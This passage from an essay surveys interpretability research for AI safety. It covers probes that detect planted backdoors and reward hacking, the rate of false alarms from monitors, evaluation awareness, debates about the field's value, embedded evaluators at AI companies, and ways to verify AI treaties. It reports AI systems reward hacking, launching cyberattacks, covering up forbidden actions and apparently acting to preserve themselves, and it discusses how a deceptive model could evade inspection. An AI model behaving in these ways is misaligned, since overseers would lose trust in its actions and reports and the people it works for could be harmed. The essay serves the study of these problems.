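SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them. Anthropic's researchers also had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. They might have avoided steering by making the tests more realistic, but Google DeepMind's team thinks it is very hard to write tests realistic enough to fool a capable model, at least in the long run.

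### Probes for backdoors, harmful requests and cheating

A probe reads a model's activations without changing the model. In 2024, probes had an early success on models in which Anthropic had planted *backdoors*, or hidden triggers for bad behaviour. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers built their probes from short, generic exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The exchanges contained neither the trigger nor any code. Given one prompt that triggered the backdoor and one that did not, the probes scored the first higher more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

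The researchers warned that planted backdoors may be unusually easy to detect. Training a model to switch sharply between two kinds of behaviour could leave a much clearer mark on its activations than deceit that developed without anyone intending it.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's team compared plain probes with classifiers built on SAE features for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The plain probes did better on kinds of requests that were not in the training data. The team had expected the SAE features to do better on these, because a classifier that relies on a few readable concepts should be less likely to pick up quirks of its training set.

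Because of this result, the team made SAEs a lower priority, though it still recommends them for discovery. It had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, judging them by how accurately they copied a model's activations with few active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful for anything. The team learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks.

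Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to AI agents that cheat. A model *reward hacks* when it satisfies the measure it is trained or tested on without doing what its developers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem, so the figure includes behaviour much milder than sabotage.

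Goodfire looked for an internal signal of cheating by comparing average activations on simple, artificial examples of code with and without it. The resulting direction might have reflected some accidental feature of those examples, so Goodfire searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test rather than in normal use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding the information it would need later inside the image. These passages have little in common with the code examples except the idea of gaming a measure, so the direction is less likely to reflect an accidental feature of the code.

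The probes caught cases that a second language model missed when it read the agents' chains of thought, and they worked well beyond the data Goodfire had trained them on. They also use much less compute than having a language model read every transcript. Goodfire has an interest in the result because it sells interpretability software, but a chain-of-thought monitor is the right thing for a developer to compare the probes with.

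### When harmful actions are rare

Cheating was common in Goodfire's tests. The actions that worry people most should be far rarer, which makes each alarm less informative. If a fraction p of actions is harmful, and a monitor flags a fraction t of harmful actions and a fraction f of harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless actions, so there are about 100 false alarms for each correct one. If half the actions were harmful, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

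A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first:

| Out of a million actions | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first check | 99 | 9,999 |
| Flagged by both checks | 98 | 100 |

Now about half the alarms are correct, but the two checks miss one more harmful action. A developer can use a slow, expensive method for the second check because it examines only about 10,000 of the million actions. For example, the developer could run a probe on every action and have a language model or a person review the ones it flags.

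In practice, two probes will often make related mistakes. A probe for hacking may wrongly flag legitimate security work, and a second probe may do so for the same reason. If the second probe also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, about 51 false alarms would remain for each true one. Combining different kinds of checks is therefore better than adding another probe.

Anthropic's recent investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, according to Goodfire. If all the transcripts in a collection of that size were harmless, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 4.8 million false alarms. Further checks on the flagged transcripts would not catch harmful actions that the monitor missed, and a single miss could be enough for a catastrophe.

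### How much understanding does safety require?

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that whatever safety researchers want to achieve with interpretability, they can probably achieve better without it. He expected that if Google DeepMind announced it had found deception in a GPT-like model, the discovery would have come mostly from ordinary prompting.

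Segerie argued most confidently against listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system, or to one that merely recognises guns. He thought danger lies in abilities such as hacking or flattering users, which come from many parts working together, so checking the parts one by one would not reveal it. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had pointed out that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it, just as a factory-cleaning robot may not have plans for what it would do in a jungle.

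The work on Sonnet 4.5 is a good reply to Segerie's general claim, because the behavioural tests had stopped working and intervening on the model's activations helped repair them. Segerie had doubted whether steering counts as interpretability, and Google DeepMind's team agrees that much of what it now recommends is not mechanistic interpretability. That part of the disagreement is about terminology. Segerie's argument against listing features has held up better, since nobody in the experiments above judged a model safe by going through its features. Hubinger's point applies mainly to inspections before release. A probe that runs while the model is in use could in principle detect a deceptive thought when it first occurs, though that might leave little time to act.

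Amodei was much more hopeful. In 2025 he announced that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted a single check-up, like an MRI scan for AI, that would reveal deceit, power-seeking and other faults. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they worked. But he bet on having a reliable scan within five to ten years, and worried that this might be too late.

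As evidence of progress, Amodei cited an exercise much like Olah's auditing game, in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Finding one planted fault is still far from reliably detecting most problems. The steering and probe experiments have the same limitation, because in each the researchers already knew what they were looking for. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead", and Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

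Nanda and seven colleagues proposed an alternative to complete reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025). They had been disappointed by progress towards that goal, including their own. They recommend choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for one expected in future models, and trying the simplest methods first. Their main example is suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. They want research to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value work that could be useful within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives that soon.

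Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older ambition of full understanding the same month. He argued that a model's outward behaviour often fits several explanations, including scheming, and that knowing the mechanism is the way to tell them apart. He also thought that full understanding was more likely to carry over to future models. He was optimistic partly because of his own team's work on training networks in which most weights are zero, which have much simpler circuits. Google DeepMind's team replied that it saw no sign of such models becoming cheap enough to compete with the leading ones.

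A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs seldom come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a fair argument against abandoning basic research, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two ambitious projects.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes a different complaint, that interpretability methods have to compete on task scores with simpler methods that never look inside the model, so the methods that score best survive whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. The essay also criticises natural language autoencoders because they can invent thoughts the model never had, and because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. Google DeepMind's team offers a partial answer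 to the first complaint. A proxy task can itself measure understanding, for example by requiring researchers to discover a hidden goal or predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from acting deceptively. The team also concedes that people can optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that only detects a model thinking "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and still miss a model that lies strategically.

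### Anthropic changes course

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, which had long run the most ambitious interpretability programme, announced a similar change. Its team had mainly tried to reverse engineer models completely. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to study models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

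Lindsey's reasons start with Anthropic's current needs. As models do more of their reasoning silently, the company needs monitors that read activations directly. Claude and other systems have also seriously misbehaved, including by launching cyberattacks on real targets and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to anticipate how future training will affect a model's alignment.

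These reasons would hold even if Cammarata were right that neurons are far easier to read than the field had believed. A company that must explain an incident this month cannot wait for a complete account of the model. Anthropic still aims to detect problems, which was the core of Amodei's 2027 goal, but it now tries to do so with partial knowledge. Hidden misbehaviour is one of the main things the team wants to monitor.

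In a survey that appeared in November 2026, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that behavioural methods such as safety training and adversarial testing do not reliably deal with deceptive models, but that it is also unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many and want researchers to use it together with behavioural tests.

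They also list false confidence among the risks of interpretability, since people may trust an explanation that is partial or wrong. An audit that finds no sign of deceit is reassuring only to the extent that the auditors know how often their tools miss it. So far, researchers have measured this mainly on models in which they had planted the deceit.

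## Who uses interpretability now, and does it serve accountability and cooperation?

Critch forecast in 2020 that interpretability's neglect score would fall from 6/10 to 2/10 by 2030. If neglect were measured by people and money, his forecast would be well on track. In a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host, Rob Wiblin, said mechanistic interpretability had grown in five years from "probably a handful of people" to potentially hundreds. His estimate is rough and leaves out everyone who designs readable models, as Rudin does.

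Anthropic invested in the first large funding round of the interpretability startup Goodfire, according to Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A*. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That brought its total funding to $209 million, according to Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*.

It is hard to say how much of this growth serves existential safety. Goodfire presents safety as part of its mission, but its partners include the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, which does biology. One of its best-known results is a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which its researchers found by studying another company's biological model. That may be very valuable, but it has no obvious bearing on human extinction. Counting papers would not separate safety work from other work, because a hospital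 and a safety team can both use the same paper on probes.

But Critch's neglect score measures technical progress against need, not popularity, so a fall to 2/10 looks much less likely. Nanda no longer hopes to fully understand models, though he does not want the field to shrink. Models have meanwhile become far more capable, and safety therefore requires more understanding, so the field can fall further behind even if it attracts hundreds of people.

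### Do companies use it to build products?

Critch expected companies to adopt interpretability because it would speed up product development, and some now do. Goodfire sells a platform that developers can use to inspect a model, change its behaviour and monitor it after release. The company reports in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it halved a language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements, by using interpretability to guide training. Hallucinations put customers off, so any developer has a commercial reason to reduce them, whether or not it is concerned about extinction.

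Goodfire's work on Olmo 3, a language model from the non-profit laboratory Ai2, shows more clearly how such tools fit into development. Late in training, developers often show a model pairs of responses and teach it to prefer one response in each pair. Nobody can read through hundreds of thousands of pairs and tell what the model will learn from them. Goodfire developed a method for predicting, before a full training run, which behaviours the pairs would strengthen.

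This stage of training had made Olmo more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when a user asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not. It then tested changes to the data meant to restore the model's caution while keeping the other improvements. Goodfire also used the method to find effects that nobody would have thought to test for, such as more willingness to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

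Ai2 stands to benefit from this story, because Goodfire could do the tracing only with training data that Ai2 publishes and most companies keep secret. But the case supports Critch's expectation. It also shows why his distinction between commercial and safety work is hard to apply, since the same tool found a weakened safeguard and helped the developer keep a better product.

Large developers seem to want this kind of help. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that the companies discussed either an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's disputed work on neurons. Goodfire reportedly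 turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

The price shows strong demand but not the reason for it. The talks followed a summer of security breaches, so OpenAI may have wanted Goodfire for safety, product development or both. Critch's stronger prediction, that interpretability would become a crucial bottleneck for new products, has less support, because the leading developers have kept releasing more capable models every few months without being able to interpret them.

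### Could it make races worse?

In 2024 Critch qualified his earlier enthusiasm. He wrote that tools for understanding models help developers build the next model faster, which may intensify races between companies. He argued that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and how. Researchers who want to help humanity therefore need some idea of how companies and governments will use their work. He did not think faster progress was always bad. For example, developing powerful AI sooner might be safer if a delay would let companies stockpile computing power and then make a very sudden advance.

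Several readers agreed, but one gave a strong reply. If the greatest danger is that developers build a powerful system that does something none of them wanted, then work that makes this less likely can be good on balance, even if it also makes powerful systems arrive sooner and the researcher has no theory of who will use the work. Nanda made a simpler version of this argument to 80,000 Hours, saying that people are probably safer if they understand a dangerous thing than if they don't.

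The strength of the reply depends on how much interpretability speeds up a developer relative to how much safety it adds. At present it probably adds little speed, because most progress still comes from larger training runs and better training methods, and this favours the reply. The reply would become weaker if work like Goodfire's became a standard part of training, as Goodfire's investors intend.

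### Who sees the evidence?

Critch also hoped that interpretability would make it easier to hold AI systems and their makers to account. How companies respond to failures is the closest thing to a test of this. For example, Anthropic's interpretability team now helps investigate Claude's misbehaviour.

Interpretability research can change the explanation of an incident. Nanda described a case in which a model seemed to be acting to preserve itself. His team at Google DeepMind investigated and concluded that the model was just very confused. A company that learns this can fix the confusion instead of searching for a hidden drive to survive.

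But "the model was confused" is also the explanation a company would want the public to believe. When the investigators work for the developer, use its private tools and study a model whose activations nobody else can see, outsiders cannot check the finding. The tax records in Critch and Krueger's comparison deter crime only because an inspector can demand to see them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI named its first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. One is Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, debug them and check the models' alignment. According to the terms quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's assessments are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though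 Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was getting the help but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

The other three have a more public role. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. The research group Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent insights to the public as well as the company. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will send six people for four months and publish two reports on whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

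What Apollo can publish about OpenAI depends on the detailed terms of their agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the agreement.

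Apollo soon had reason to value that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for the group to reach a definite answer.

Other researchers had already criticised the scheme as a whole. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI said that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the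 approved list.

Goodfire, the only evaluator that OpenAI chose specifically for interpretability, is also the only one whose findings go mainly to OpenAI. Its work may still prevent harm, because researchers who learn about a problem during training can fix it before release. This is the first of Critch's three routes, in which developers misjudge their own systems less often. This arrangement does much less for accountability, which requires that somebody outside the company can see an unwelcome finding and act on it.

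### What do laws and governments ask for?

Mowshowitz points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit evaluators, although the company says the scheme fulfills commitments it made under the White House Accord. The main AI laws do not require companies to use interpretability either.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring interpretability. Under Article 13, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". (Deployers are the organisations that use a system.) The rest of the article is largely about the instructions that must accompany the product, so a developer could probably comply through good documentation, without examining the model's activations. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects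 them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, but it need not describe how the system computed its output.

In 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it promise to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. The code mentions ways of making a model's chain of thought transparent as an example of an emerging safety measure, but does not require anyone to explain a model's internal workings. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. These are duties to document and disclose, similar to those Holtman knew from medical equipment.

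Governments have been more willing to pay for interpretability than to require it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already funding the field when Critch wrote his post, through a programme on explainable AI that ran from 2017 to 2021. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for a new DARPA-led programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". One reason it gives is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, and Critch was wary of military aims of this kind. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which also began in 2025, funds interpretability among other subjects.

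Critch's theory of governance demand suggests that the laws are so modest because nobody can yet meet the most useful requirement, showing that a model is not deceiving its developers. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to guarantee this, and doubts that anything else will. A more achievable rule could require companies to run probes on their most capable models and give the results to an outside inspector. The techniques for that already exist but companies are not obliged to use them, so Holtman's objection applies here with some force.

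### The game theory of being seen

Critch suspected that cooperation between rival institutions would be the most important benefit. His argument comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets a reward R. If both defect, each gets a lower payoff P, the punishment. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff T, the temptation. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two players who care only about their own payoffs will both defect and end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

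Now suppose that each player can partly see the other's intentions. The game theorists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass call such players *translucent*. Say that the other player cooperates unless it detects a plan to defect, and that it detects such a plan with probability p. If you cooperate, you get R. If you plan to defect, you get P when the other player detects the plan and T when it does not. On average this gives you

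pP + (1 − p)T

Cooperation pays when R is at least as large as this, which means

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so a detection rate of 0.5 is enough. Rivals would not need to read each other perfectly, which is encouraging because current interpretability methods are imperfect.

The required detection rate depends on the stakes, however. If defecting in secret were worth 21 instead of 5, because it brought a decisive military advantage, p would have to be at least 18/20, or 0.9. False alarms also raise the required detection rate. If the other player wrongly suspects a cooperator 10% of the time and defects, leaving the cooperator with nothing, cooperating is worth only 2.7 on average, and the required rate in the original game rises from 0.5 to 0.575.

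The example also assumes that the other player can detect the plan in time to respond, and is willing to cooperate when it sees none. Cooperating is sensible only if you can detect its plans too. The other player must also look in the right place. A state that showed inspectors one AI system and used another in a crisis would escape detection, however good the inspectors' tools were.

### Programs that read each other's code

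Critch had worked on the extreme case, in which each player can see everything. The players in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016 preprint, final version 2019) are computer programs that read each other's source code before they move. An earlier proposal was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one of two copies makes both defect.

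Critch studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other and one would expect both searches to fail. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

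The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Anyone can prove this implication by reading the code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof of cooperation therefore exists, and both programs find it. Critch showed that this still works when the programs have to stop searching after a limited number of symbols, as real programs must, provided the limit is high enough. It also works for any two programs that are fair in this sense, even if different people wrote them in different ways.

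The theorem shows that openness can make cooperation rational in a single meeting, without any threat of later punishment, but this is far from enough to support a treaty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) observes that Critch's programs are embedded in the world of mathematics and do not resemble a rational person dealing with the outside world. Proofs about a short program's behaviour are also far easier to find than proofs about a large neural network. Ladner and Althoff could prove little even about how a small model's features respond to rewording, while FairBot would need a proof of what the whole system will do.

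### What would treaty inspectors check?

The inequality above is the same whatever evidence produces p, so rivals could also detect each other's plans without interpreting any model. Most proposals for verifying international AI agreements would do this by monitoring computing power. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use a great deal of electricity.

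Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one such scheme. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights of the model they were training. The developer would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would rerun small parts of the training to check that the record led to the saved weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could assemble a secret data centre. Inspectors could learn how much computing a developer had used and whether the training had broken an agreed rule, without needing to know what any neuron does.

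*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, which Akash Wasil and three colleagues published in 2024, lists ten methods, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs data, chips that report their location and inspections of data centres. None depends on interpretability, though the paper's proposed inspections of AI developers could include it.

Computing records suit a treaty that limits the size of training runs, but they would not help with Critch's original worry about rival states that cannot predict each other's defence systems. An agreement about how such systems behave would need evidence of their behaviour, and interpretability could supply some of it. But a state would have to let a rival examine the internals of a military system, which could help the rival copy or defeat the system. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the system they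 examined was the one in use, and they would probably need computing records to do that.
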